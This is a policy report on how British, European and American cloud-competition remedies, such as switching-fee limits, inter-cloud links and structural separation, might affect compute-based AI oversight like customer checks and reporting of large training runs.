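# Cloud Competition Policy and Compute-Based AI Governance

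## Why cloud competition and AI oversight might conflict

Cloud computing customers rent computers in someone else's data center over the internet instead of buying, housing and cooling their own. Amazon, Microsoft and Google receive most of the world's spending on cloud computing, and competition authorities in several countries suspect that more customers would leave these companies if leaving were cheaper.

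People who work on AI safety look at the same companies for a different reason. Developers train and run AI models on specialised chips, tens of thousands at a time, and governments can see and count the computing power of those chips, usually called *compute*. Compute governance means overseeing AI by monitoring, allocating or restricting access to compute. Several proposals would put legal duties on compute providers, the companies that own or operate AI chips and either rent them out or use them at large scale themselves. Providers would have to check who their customers are, report large training runs and cut off customers who break the rules. These duties look easier to organise with five providers than with five hundred, and competition policy appears to favour the larger number.

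### From chip to developer

The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips, and its graphics processors (GPUs) have become the standard hardware for AI. Nvidia outsources the manufacturing, mostly to TSMC in Taiwan, which uses lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build. Other firms assemble the chips into servers, data-center operators supply power, cooling and network connections, and cloud companies rent the computing capacity to AI developers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, finds that each level of this chain has few suppliers and that they are increasingly expanding into neighbouring levels.

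The table gives the leading companies' shares. The figures for machines, manufacturing and design were collected in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) and are now some years old. The ownership figure comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, and the revenue figure comes from market data reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026).

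| Layer | Leading companies | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines for the most advanced chips | ASML | sole maker | 2024 |
| Contract manufacturing of advanced chips | TSMC | about 90% | 2020 |
| Design of data-center GPUs | Nvidia | over 90% | early 2020s |
| Ownership of AI compute | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71% | end of 2025 |
| Revenue from cloud infrastructure | Amazon (26%), Microsoft (19%), Google (16%) | 61% | third quarter of 2026 |

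Nvidia's share covers only GPUs, and Google designs a rival chip, the TPU. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google holds around a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022, about three quarters of it on TPUs. Google's own chips therefore supply nearly a fifth of the total, so Nvidia dominates chip design less than its GPU share suggests.

Chip ownership is a better guide for AI oversight than cloud revenue, which includes a lot of ordinary business computing unrelated to AI and leaves out Meta, which owns many AI chips but has no cloud business. Ownership has become more concentrated since the start of 2024, when the same five companies, the *hyperscalers*, held 63%. Yet the number of sellers has also been growing. CoreWeave, the best-known *neocloud* (a newer company that mainly rents out AI chips), has 2% of cloud revenue, and SpaceX and the AI developer Anthropic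 entered the top ten for the first time in 2026.

The AI developers at the end of the chain mostly rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts different chips into a common unit, the equivalent of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and both owned very few of them. Google DeepMind was using about 1.6 million, which belonged to its parent company. Chips can also be rented through more than one company. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and rents it on to its own customers, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes, and Google, which rents out capacity to much of the industry, now rents from SpaceX. In such cases, one company knows the customer and another owns the chips, so a law about "the provider" would have to specify which one it means.

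### What makes compute governable

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI because it is quantifiable, detectable and excludable, and because its supply chain is concentrated. A government would struggle to control AI through data or algorithms, which are easy to copy, or through talent, which is hard to measure.

Compute is quantifiable because chips have known speeds, so the size of a training run can be measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP. Sastry and colleagues assume that an H100 chip achieves 30% of its peak of 990 trillion operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 94 million chip-hours, or roughly 43,000 H100s working for ninety days.

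A cluster of that size is usually detectable because it uses so much power. By the power ratings that Sastry and colleagues cite, 43,000 H100s draw about 55 megawatts before cooling, so the building that houses them needs permits and a large grid connection. But an owner could put a data center underground or inside another industrial site, and satellite photographs don't show what the machines are computing. Finding that out requires asking the company that runs them.

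Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it from the network. Nobody has that control over an algorithm once it is published. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption method.

Concentration is the only one of the four properties that describes the industry rather than the hardware, and the only one that depends directly on the number of clouds. Sastry and colleagues treat it as strengthening the other three. If ten companies divided Amazon's data centers between them, every chip would be as fast, as bulky and as easy to unplug as before. The split also wouldn't change the upper layers of the supply chain, so controls on chip sales would still involve the same few manufacturers and designers.

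The hardware properties that make compute useful for oversight lose some of their practical value when many companies own the chips. One provider can total a customer's compute from its own bills, but if the customer uses ten providers, someone has to combine records from all ten. To shut a customer out of compute altogether, every company with enough chips to matter has to refuse service.

### Four roles for compute providers

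Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, worked out in detail what providers might do. Their models are banks and airlines, which already check identities and turn people away on the state's behalf. They propose four roles:

- **Securer.** The provider protects its customers' models, for example by preventing the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone could use to run a copy.
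- **Record keeper.** It stores data on who used how much compute, so that investigators can trace a harmful system back to its developer.
- **Verifier.** It checks what customers tell it or the government. If a developer declares several small training runs, the provider can compare that with the pattern of use and notice a single large one.
- **Enforcer.** It withholds compute, for instance by refusing to start a run above the reporting threshold until the developer proves that it has notified the government.

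Records, verification and enforcement are of little use if the name on the account is false. Nearly every such scheme therefore includes know-your-customer (KYC) duties, which are legal duties to verify who a customer is and who ultimately owns it.

Heim and colleagues judged much of this feasible with the tools providers had in 2024. Providers already keep usage records for billing and can close accounts. Heim and colleagues thought it was likely feasible to recognise a large training run from technical data, but not to check what data went into a model unless the provider looked at the customer's code and files.

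Heim and colleagues argue that supervision should be less burdensome than in finance, because far fewer companies can host the training of a frontier model than can offer bank accounts. But a developer could split its training among several providers to avoid notice, so they propose standardising reports and combining them across companies. In a footnote, they say they expect little effect on competition, since the duties would fall only on providers with large AI clusters and on customers spending tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Even if this narrow scope keeps oversight from harming competition, it does not settle whether competition harms oversight.

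### Compute as an antitrust problem

Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua had already brought the two subjects together in *Compute and Antitrust* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). They criticised competition lawyers for writing a great deal about data and online platforms but very little about compute, even though the compute supply chain had high barriers to entry and, at some stages, only one or two firms. They considered compute under the main branches of competition law (mergers, abuse of dominance, cartels and state aid) and found issues to examine in each. They put Amazon's share of the cloud market at 32%, Microsoft's at 21% and Google's at 8%. These shares add up to 61%, the same total as in the 2026 figures. The two sets of figures come from different market trackers, so the match is partly coincidence, but it suggests that Google has gained share largely from Amazon and that the market as a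 whole has not opened up.

They also argued that compute is a practical unit of regulation. An authority that suspects a company of hoarding talent has no good way to measure that talent, and staff can resign if the authority orders the company to transfer them. The value of data depends on how rare, recent and reliable it is, and privacy law may forbid sharing it. Data centers, by contrast, stay where they are when they change owners. In a workshop version of *Compute and Antitrust*, Belfield (2023) gave the example of splitting a cloud provider into two companies with similar numbers of data centers, adjusted for quality.

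The qualities that make compute appealing to people in AI safety also make a cloud company comparatively easy to break up. Belfield and Hua saw this as an advantage and did not discuss how a break-up would affect safety oversight. They did identify a possible conflict with cartel law. Chipmakers might agree to build security features into AI chips, and a badly drafted agreement could shut out new competitors.

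In *On Labs and Fabs*, Aguirre (2024) raises the effect of market structure on oversight as a question for further research. A concentrated industry might adopt common safety standards sooner, such as monitors or shutdown mechanisms built into chips. It might also collude or capture its regulator more easily. Aguirre distinguishes horizontal concentration (few rivals at one level) from vertical integration (one owner at several levels), and suspects that vertical integration makes oversight harder because an integrated company can keep its chip numbers and the size of its training runs private. This is why outsiders know less about Google's TPUs than about Nvidia's GPUs.

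### The suspected conflict, step by step

The worry about competition policy can be put as an argument:

1. Some AI safety rules depend on compute providers to identify customers, report large training runs and cut off offenders.
2. Such a rule fails if even one provider with enough chips for a large run ignores it, because an offender can go there.
3. The more providers have enough chips, the likelier it is that at least one of them ignores the rule.
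4. Competition remedies in the cloud market increase the number of providers with enough chips.
5. Therefore competition remedies in the cloud market weaken these safety rules.

The claim that one lax provider is enough (premise 2) is too strong for some purposes, since a government that learns of nine out of ten large training runs still knows a good deal about the industry. But the claim is close to true for stopping a determined offender. For that purpose, the number of companies that own enough compute for a large run matters more than whether the five largest owners hold 63% or 71% of the world's compute. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs 43,000 H100s, about 2.5% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and a company can own that many without being anywhere near the size of a hyperscaler. A higher reporting threshold would reduce the number of companies capable of a reportable run, but it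 would also leave out smaller runs.

Premise 3, that more providers mean more risk, is the intuition behind the whole worry, and some invented numbers can illustrate it. Suppose each provider has a 5% chance of neglecting its duties, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* providers is negligent is then 1 − 0.95^*n*, which is about 23% for five providers and 92% for fifty. For fifty providers to carry the same 23% risk as five, each one's chance of negligence would have to fall to about 0.5%.

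The weak point in this argument is the 5%, which may change as the market does. Inspections and fines can lower it. Concentration can raise it if a provider is so large that the government hesitates to punish it, or if the provider owns a stake in the developer it is supposed to monitor. Failures may also be correlated, since providers that buy the same compliance software will miss the same customers. And an offender has to find the negligent provider, which is harder when the provider has no reason to advertise its negligence. Premise 3 is therefore plausible for a fixed standard of supervision but doubtful as a general rule.

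### Which remedies add providers

Competition policy covers at least four kinds of measures with different effects, so Premise 4, that remedies increase the number of capable providers, does not apply equally to all of them.

A *switching remedy* makes it cheaper or easier to move between cloud providers or to use several at once. An authority might cap the fees that providers charge for moving data out, or require them to make their services work together. Such an order does not immediately change who owns the chips, but it can affect oversight when providers differ in strictness, because a customer who dislikes one provider's questions can leave more cheaply. Customers may also spread their work over several clouds, which scatters the usage records. Smaller providers could eventually win enough business to build large clusters, but that would be slow and uncertain.

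*Structural separation* stops one company from operating in two linked businesses, such as cloud services and AI development. If Google had to part with DeepMind, the result would be one cloud company and one developer. The number of compute providers would rise only if DeepMind took a large stock of chips with it. Separation might well improve oversight, however. When Google trains a model on its own hardware, the developer and the provider that would check it are the same company, so Heim and colleagues have to specify that their proposed duties also apply to internal use. Independent companies have a contract and a bill, and each keeps its own copy. Aguirre compares this to taxation, where it seems fairly well established by research that vertically integrated firms are better at evading tax.

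*Breaking one cloud company into several* deliberately adds providers, but only a few. Splitting one of five hyperscalers in two gives six, which raises the chance of at least one negligent provider from 23% to 26% on the invented figures above. Both successors would be large, well known and probably staffed by people who had done the same compliance work for the old company.

*Public or subsidised capacity* is harder to classify. The OECD suggests that competition agencies might argue for public compute resources to help overcome the economies of scale that favour large incumbents. A state supercomputer adds a provider, but one owned by the government that wants the oversight. Vouchers that researchers spend at existing clouds add no providers. Subsidies to private newcomers could add many, though these would tend to be young companies with little experience of checking customers.

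New providers are also entering the market without help from any authority. Spending on cloud infrastructure grew by 55% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to Haranas, and the twenty largest sellers now include CoreWeave, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI. John Dinsdale, chief analyst at Synergy Research Group, which compiled the data, expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some consolidation to follow. For now, high demand for AI chips is adding more compute providers than a cap on data-transfer fees is likely to.

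## The British and European cloud investigations and what their remedies change

Since 2025, Britain and the European Union have both tried to make it easier for customers to leave Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure. Nearly all their measures are switching remedies, and neither has ordered a break-up. The two cases therefore show what happens to AI oversight when an authority makes it easier to switch providers without trying to create new ones.

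### What the British investigation found

The *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) by Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), concluded in July 2025 that competition in cloud services was not working well. British customers spent £10.5 billion on these services in 2024, and their spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020. The CMA distinguished between renting raw computing resources, such as processing and storage, and renting platforms on which customers build and run applications. Across Britain and the European Economic Area, AWS and Microsoft each had 30–40% of the market for raw resources. Microsoft had 20–30% of the platform market, and AWS had 10–20%. Google was third in both markets, with 5–10% of each.

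AWS and Microsoft had also earned returns well above their cost of capital for several years. As an illustration, the CMA said that British customers would overpay by about £500 million a year if prices were 5% higher than in a well-functioning market. It did not estimate how much they were actually overpaying.

Fewer than 1% of customers switch provider in a year. The CMA attributed this partly to *egress fees*, the charges for moving data out of a cloud, and partly to technical differences. Each cloud has its own features and interfaces, so a customer who moves has to rewrite software and retrain staff. Providers also tie customers in with free credits and with discounts for committing to a certain level of spending. The CMA cleared the discounts because rivals can profitably compete against them, and it found no present harm from the credits that large providers offer.

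The CMA objected to Microsoft's software licensing. Many companies depend on Microsoft products such as Windows Server and the database program SQL Server, which they can run on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, or on a rival's. For some products, Microsoft charged AWS and Google a higher wholesale price than some of its own cloud customers paid at retail. Customers with existing licences for certain products mostly could not use those licences on AWS or Google. The CMA concluded that these practices weakened the two companies best placed to compete with Microsoft.

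AI chips play a small part in the findings. The CMA noted that Microsoft, AWS and Google were strong in *accelerated compute*, its term for computing on specialised chips, and other cloud companies were much weaker. But it found that renting out such chips was not yet having a significant effect on competition in cloud infrastructure. Accelerated compute is not a substitute for ordinary cloud services, and the customers who rent it are few and mostly AI developers. The CMA expected AI to matter more over time.

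The British remedies therefore concern a market where banks, retailers and government departments are far more typical customers than OpenAI. They could still affect frontier developers, although nobody designed them with the training of large models in mind.

### Voluntary commitments in place of a cloud case

The group that ran the investigation recommended that the CMA's board consider giving AWS and Microsoft *strategic market status* in cloud services. This legal designation lets the CMA impose binding rules of conduct on companies with entrenched power in a digital market. The board took a different course in *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), published on 31 March, which announced a formal investigation of Microsoft's business software and set out steps that the two companies had taken or promised voluntarily.

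| Subject | AWS | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Free data transfer for customers who leave | Period extended from 90 to 180 days | Period extended from 60 to 180 days |
| Data transfer for customers who use several clouds | At cost, as a contractual right | At cost, as a contractual right, including on its premium network in Britain |
| Direct links to other large clouds | Google first, then Microsoft in summer 2026, with a free tier | AWS by summer 2026, Google by early 2027 |
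| Managing several clouds together | Tool for using AWS identities with outside services; shared control panel in development | Existing control panel extended to cover more of Google Cloud |
| Licensing of Microsoft software | Does not apply | No material progress |

Kip Meek, who had chaired the investigation, called the decision "perfectly sensible and pragmatic" in The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. Simon Hansford of Civo, a small British cloud provider, warned in the same article that voluntary commitments from technology giants are difficult to enforce. His objection applies more to the promise to keep improving a control panel, which gives customers little specific to enforce, than to free data transfer, which customers can insist on without the CMA's help once it is in their contracts.

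The board checked progress in October 2026. By then, AWS and Microsoft had dropped fees for departing customers and started linking their data centers directly to those of rivals, according to *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026). The CMA now wanted them to make it easier for customers to manage logins and access across clouds and to move whole systems between providers. In November it followed up with a questionnaire for developers, listed in the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026), about access management and Kubernetes, open-source software for running programs on large numbers of machines, which most clouds support.

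The CMA plans another update in spring 2027. Microsoft has welcomed the CMA's provisional view that the company's position in cloud does not warrant a designation. The CMA still has not ruled out a full cloud investigation, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026).

The software case has moved faster. The CMA opened it in May 2026 and proposed in October to give Microsoft strategic market status in business software, including Windows, Office, security tools, server software and databases. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of 13 February 2027 for the final ruling. Designation would allow the CMA to order changes to Microsoft's licence terms, but would not change them by itself.

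In its March decision, the CMA also said that technological sovereignty, the right level of resilience and broader questions of security policy are for the government to decide. Oversight of AI developers would presumably also be a matter for the government, so the CMA would not be the obvious body to notice if a cloud remedy weakened that oversight.

### The European Union's binding rules

The European Commission has chosen to use binding rules. In November 2025 it opened three investigations under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a law that imposes special duties on large digital platforms known as *gatekeepers*. In two of them, it examined whether AWS and Azure should count as gatekeepers. On 8 December 2026 the Commission decided that both do, making them the first cloud services subject to the law. They have six months to comply, until early June 2027.

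Neither service had met the DMA's usual numerical thresholds, which include 45 million monthly end users in the EU. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, explains that cloud companies mostly sell to businesses under large contracts, which makes individual users hard to count. The Commission relied on other evidence. The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* says that the two companies have led the market for nearly two decades and that proprietary technical features make their services hard to leave. It also says that their large investments in AI services reinforce this position. The Commission therefore gave AI more weight than the CMA had seventeen months earlier.

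It is less clear what the designation will require. Kirkwood identifies two duties that fit cloud services reasonably well. Gatekeepers may not restrict users from switching between software services accessed through the platform, and they must let users export their data continuously and in real time. The drafters wrote few of the other duties with cloud computing in mind. In the third investigation, which is still open, the Commission is examining whether the DMA can deal with cloud markets effectively. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. Foo (2026), in *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules*, reported that Amazon has said it will challenge the decision in court and that Microsoft has criticised the Commission for ignoring Google Cloud's growing power.

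A separate EU law, the Data Act, applies to cloud providers generally. *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft guidance from the Dutch regulator ACM. Under that guidance, providers may not charge customers for switching after 12 January 2027 begins, though some fees for using clouds in parallel may remain. The Data Act has already influenced the British commitments. In September 2025, Microsoft capped its fees for parallel use at cost in both Britain and the EU, in line with the law.

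### Transfer fees

Lower transfer fees remove one reason for customers to stay with their provider and may lead some to switch to another existing one. The effect is probably modest. Even if the British switching rate tripled, more than 97% of customers would keep their provider in any given year. The CMA wrote in March 2026 that it remained to be seen how far the changes would widen customers' choice.

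The fees for moving data to another provider hardly matter to frontier developers. The 94 million H100-hours of a 10^26 FLOP training run would cost roughly $188 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each chip. A dataset of 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process, takes up about 60 terabytes at four bytes each, and moving it would cost $5,400 if the old provider charges 9 cents a gigabyte. Even 10 petabytes of video would cost $900,000 to move, less than half a percent of the computing cost.

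The CMA found that transfer fees most affect smaller customers and those who store a lot of data relative to their total spending. Frontier developers are large customers that store little data relative to their spending. They are more likely to stay with a provider because of a long contract, a shortage of chips elsewhere, or software written for one type of chip. A developer that wanted to leave a strict provider could already afford the transfer fees before they were abolished.

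Lower fees could also help small clouds win business, as the CMA hopes. But the barriers to entry it described are mainly the cost of data centers, networks and servers, most of which a provider cannot recover if it leaves the market. Free transfers might bring a small provider more web-hosting customers, but not enough revenue to buy 43,000 H100s.

The fee rules also slightly favour leaving a cloud outright over spreading work across several, because departing customers transfer their data free of charge while customers who use two clouds in parallel pay the provider's costs for transfers. However, both companies now count moving a single service as switching. A retailer can therefore move its database from Azure to AWS without a fee, keep everything else on Azure, and end up using both clouds.

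### Direct links between clouds

A direct link is a private network connection between two providers' data centers. Customers could already build these links, but they needed their own engineers to set up and manage them. AWS and Microsoft are now turning the links into standard products, which makes it easier to keep data in one cloud and process it in another. This remedy spreads customers over several providers but doesn't add new providers. The first links connect AWS, Microsoft and Google to each other, though AWS and Microsoft both say they are open to connecting smaller clouds later.

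A developer could weaken oversight by using the links to join chips in two clouds into one large cluster, because neither provider would see the whole run. A rough calculation suggests this would be difficult. In ordinary training, all the chips exchange updates to the model after every step. For a model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, a full update is 2 terabytes, which takes 160 seconds to cross a link of 100 gigabits a second. A run of 100,000 steps would spend about 185 days on these transfers alone. Faster links would shorten the delay, and so would training methods that exchange updates less often.

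Splitting a run in time is much easier. A developer could train the model in one cloud for six weeks, then copy it to another and continue there. The model would move only once, and 2 terabytes take less than half an hour over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. The saved state of a partly trained model is several times larger than the model, but even that takes only hours. A developer could do this without the new links, so the links add little to what it could already conceal.

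### Common login and access management

Each cloud has its own system of *identity and access management*, which controls what people and programs may do in a customer's account. A company with accounts in three clouds has to set up its permissions three times and keep them consistent. The CMA's November 2026 questionnaire is about this burden.

A year earlier, AWS had announced a partial solution that lets customers use their AWS identities with outside services. In systems of this kind, a program running in one cloud obtains a signed digital token and presents it to another service, which checks the signature and admits the program without a separate password. This makes it easier to use several clouds at once but does not give anyone more chips.

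Common logins would do little to help with know-your-customer (KYC) duties. A login token shows that a program or person controls a particular account, while a KYC check is supposed to establish which legal person is behind it. A front company could have valid logins in three clouds without any of the providers learning who owns it. Providers could also verify a company's legal identity without common logins.

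Common logins could help investigators in a narrower way. If a customer uses its AWS identity to enter another cloud, the other provider's records may show which AWS account the request came from. An investigator with access to both sets of records could match the accounts. But the customer chooses whether to connect them, and one that wanted to hide a training run would keep them separate, so the records would mostly help to trace customers who are honest or careless.

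Security could improve or worsen as a result. Short-lived tokens can replace permanent passwords, which thieves can copy and use for months. But an attacker who takes over one account may also gain access to every service that accepts its tokens, possibly including the one where a developer stores its model's weights.

### Software licensing

Changes to Microsoft's licence terms would mainly move customers from Azure to AWS and Google. A company that uses Windows Server and SQL Server might choose another cloud if the software cost the same there, or might split its systems between two clouds. This could shift a lot of ordinary business spending among the three largest providers, and the licensing change is probably the British remedy with the most money at stake for them.

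The CMA's Microsoft investigation has almost no bearing on who can host frontier training. AI clusters generally run on Linux, which is free, so the price of Windows Server does not affect where a developer trains its models. The CMA also wants to examine whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Microsoft's Copilot, which could help rival developers sell their products. Those developers would still need to rent computing power, and Microsoft's licence terms do not determine which provider they use.

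### How much of a customer each provider sees

Several of these remedies make it easier to use more than one cloud, though none directly creates a provider able to host frontier training. If customers split their computing between clouds, each provider could have only a partial view of them. A provider that sees half of a customer's computing might report nothing, even though the total exceeds a legal threshold.

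How much a customer can hide this way depends on how evenly it divides its work. Suppose every provider must report training above a compute threshold *T*, a run uses *C* compute, and one provider handles the largest share, *s*. No provider has to report the run if *s* × *C* ≤ *T*, so the largest run that can go unreported is *T*/*s*.

| Division of the run | Largest share (*s*) | Largest run that no provider would report |
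|---|---|---|
| One provider | 100% | *T* |
| Main provider and a smaller one | 80% | 1.25 *T* |
| Two equal providers | 50% | 2 *T* |
| Ten equal providers | 10% | 10 *T* |

The best available evidence on how customers divide their spending comes from the CMA, which found that large customers are more likely than small ones to use several clouds but generally concentrate their spending on one main provider. If frontier developers did the same, the main provider would still see most of a training run, and only runs just above the threshold would go unreported. But the finding describes large cloud customers in general, and the CMA made it before the two companies cut their fees and linked their data centers. A developer trying to avoid a report would also divide its work with the threshold in mind.

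Such a developer would still be easy to notice. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a run of twice that size split equally between two clouds would occupy about 43,000 H100s in each for ninety days. Each provider would know that it had an enormous customer but not that the two halves belonged to the same model, and it might accept the explanation that its half was a smaller project or a service for the developer's users. The developer would need many providers with spare chips to divide the run into parts small enough to attract little attention. The growing number of companies that own large clusters therefore matters more here than the price of moving data between AWS and Azure.

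Switching clouds in the middle of a project can also split a customer's usage record, even if the customer never uses two at once, because the earlier records stay with the old provider. An investigator can join the two parts only if the old provider has kept its records and both providers have the customer under the same legal name. Heim and colleagues' proposal to combine reports across companies would face the same difficulty, because nobody can add up ten providers' figures, however accurate, if the customer used a different company name with each.

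The claim about partial views is arithmetically correct, but the British and European remedies probably add little to the problem for frontier training, because they remove costs that large developers could already afford. A reporting rule could also make up for some of the lost visibility by setting a lower threshold for providers than for developers. If providers had to report anything above a tenth of *T*, a developer would have to split a run of size *T* across at least ten of them to hide it.

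AWS and Microsoft have agreed to tell the CMA how many customers take up the new products and schemes. By spring 2027, those figures may show whether customers in general are spreading their work over more clouds. They are unlikely to show whether the few frontier developers are doing so, unless the CMA asks for separate figures on them.

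## American proposals to separate cloud companies from AI development

Several American proposals would restrict what cloud companies may own, whereas British and European authorities have mostly tried to make it easier for customers to leave a cloud company. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out AI chips, develop their own AI models and hold shares in other AI developers. The proposals would make them give up some of these businesses or shares. Ownership matters for AI oversight because a cloud company that profits from a developer's success has less reason to report the developer or cut off its access to chips.

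### What the Federal Trade Commission found

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer-protection law, ordered Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. FTC staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). According to publicly reported figures, money moves in both directions between the cloud companies and the AI developers.

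| Partnership | Investment in the developer | Developer's commitment to spend on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The staff called this arrangement circular spending because much of the investors' money came back to them as cloud revenue. One cloud company noted internally that it risked little by building data centers for its partner. If the partner ran out of money, the company could rent the chips to someone else or use them itself.

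The investments also gave cloud companies influence over AI developers and information about them, although the terms varied. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, while Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic. At least one developer could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. Cloud companies gained access to some of their partners' model specifications, training methods and financial data. At least one partnership let employees of one company work inside the other's teams. One cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's output.

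The staff identified three possible harms to competition. A cloud company might withhold scarce chips from developers it had no stake in. Contracts and technical differences might prevent developers from switching clouds. Cloud companies could also use what they learned from their partners to build competing products.

The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) supported publication but dismissed the discussion of possible harms as speculation because the study was quick and covered only three partnerships. But he shared the worry that large technology companies might control AI developers to weaken a competitive threat.

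The financial ties have since spread. By early 2026, all three cloud companies were significant investors in Anthropic, according to *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* by Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, an American research group. Nvidia had also invested in the neocloud CoreWeave and was becoming one of OpenAI's largest investors.

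### Four remedies and the harms they address

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman divide the AI industry into layers, from chips and clouds to models and applications, and argue that a few companies have too much power within and across these layers. Antitrust cases usually deal with misconduct after it has happened, but Narechania and Sitaraman want lawmakers to shape the market in advance, with tools that governments have long used for railroads, telephone networks and other utilities. They also favour public alternatives to private suppliers.

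In *How to Regulate the Cloud*, Ramzanali (2025) drafted sample legislation for the cloud layer. He calculates that the three largest cloud companies have about two-thirds of their market, compared with 35% for the three largest American banks, 63% for airlines and 68% for fixed broadband. Cloud computing is therefore about as concentrated as airlines and fixed broadband, which are much more heavily regulated.

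Ramzanali's strongest remedy is structural separation, which would require Amazon, Microsoft and Google to sell or spin off their cloud businesses. A company could then operate computing infrastructure, or the AI models and applications that run on it, but not both. Without separation, a cloud company has a conflict of interest because it may supply an AI developer, compete with it and own shares in it at the same time. After a split, the cloud company would have no AI product of its own to favour when chips are scarce. He points out that American law has kept railroads from owning coal mines and banks from owning commercial businesses.

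Separation would not by itself add compute providers. A broader rule that also covered companies developing models in their own data centers, such as Meta, could concentrate chip ownership. If Meta had to choose, it might keep its models and sell its data centers to an existing cloud company.

Non-discrimination duties would leave the companies intact but require them to treat customers equally. Ramzanali would stop cloud companies from using prices, access or quality of service to harm competitors. His examples of practices to prohibit include favouring their own applications, copying customers' tools and giving discounts to customers who commit to spending a set amount. The CMA cleared such discounts in Britain. The discounts also tend to keep a developer's computing with one provider, so banning them might spread the records an investigator would need across several providers.

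This remedy is less disruptive than separation but harder to enforce, because the cloud company would still have its own AI researchers to favor. Google, for example, could give its researchers the newest chips first and defend the choice on technical grounds. A regulator would have to determine each time whether that explanation was true.

Utility-style rules add a duty to serve all customers on reasonable terms, often together with a duty to publish prices and the grounds for refusing service. Ramzanali calls both this duty and non-discrimination "neutrality", but they address different harms. A cloud company that refused every small developer would treat them all equally and still shut them out of the market. He compares cloud computing to electricity because both are essential services delivered over a network from a distant plant. But electricity is the same whoever supplies it, while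 each cloud sells hundreds of different services, so a regulator would find it much harder to decide what terms are reasonable.

The fourth remedy is public capacity, in which the government builds or buys data centers and rents them to universities, start-ups or other customers that private cloud companies neglect. The need was clearest during the chip shortage of 2023, when one cloud company could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods, according to an internal document provided to the FTC's investigators. Regulators could also use public capacity to learn what computing costs to provide. But capacity for frontier training would be expensive. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the 43,000 H100s needed for a 10^26 FLOP run in ninety days would cost about $1.3 billion, excluding buildings and power. Slawson treats a nationalized supply of compute as a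 last resort in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*.

### Where American action stands

The proposal in Congress that most resembles Ramzanali's comes from Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic representative from Seattle. On 1 October 2026 she published a framework for a National AI Charter Act, which she has not yet introduced as a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that the framework would let companies own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. It would also ban cross-ownership of shares, interlocking boards and exclusive bundling deals.

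Representative Jayapal has confirmed that, under her plan, Amazon Web Services would have to choose between its cloud infrastructure and its AI systems. Amazon has its headquarters in her district. In *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*, Saxena (2026) compares the plan to the separation of commercial and investment banking after the crash of 1929.

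Her framework combines separation with direct safety oversight. AI companies would need a federal charter, and Congress would have to approve any company worth $1 billion or more. High-risk systems would have to pass government testing before release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. The government would therefore depend less on cloud companies to enforce its rules.

Jayapal has not defined "AI company" or explained how the ban would apply to particular corporate structures. A broad definition would affect more than the hyperscalers. SpaceX, for example, develops AI models and rents computing capacity to Google, so it might also have to choose between the two businesses.

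The FTC is investigating Microsoft over a possible monopoly in business computing, including cloud software and AI products. Fortune (2025) reported that the agency opened the investigation near the end of the Biden administration and continued it after Ferguson became chair. By February 2026, the FTC had sent demands for information to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors. Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) says that the questions covered licensing and other business practices. The investigation has not so far produced a public order requiring Microsoft to separate any of its businesses.

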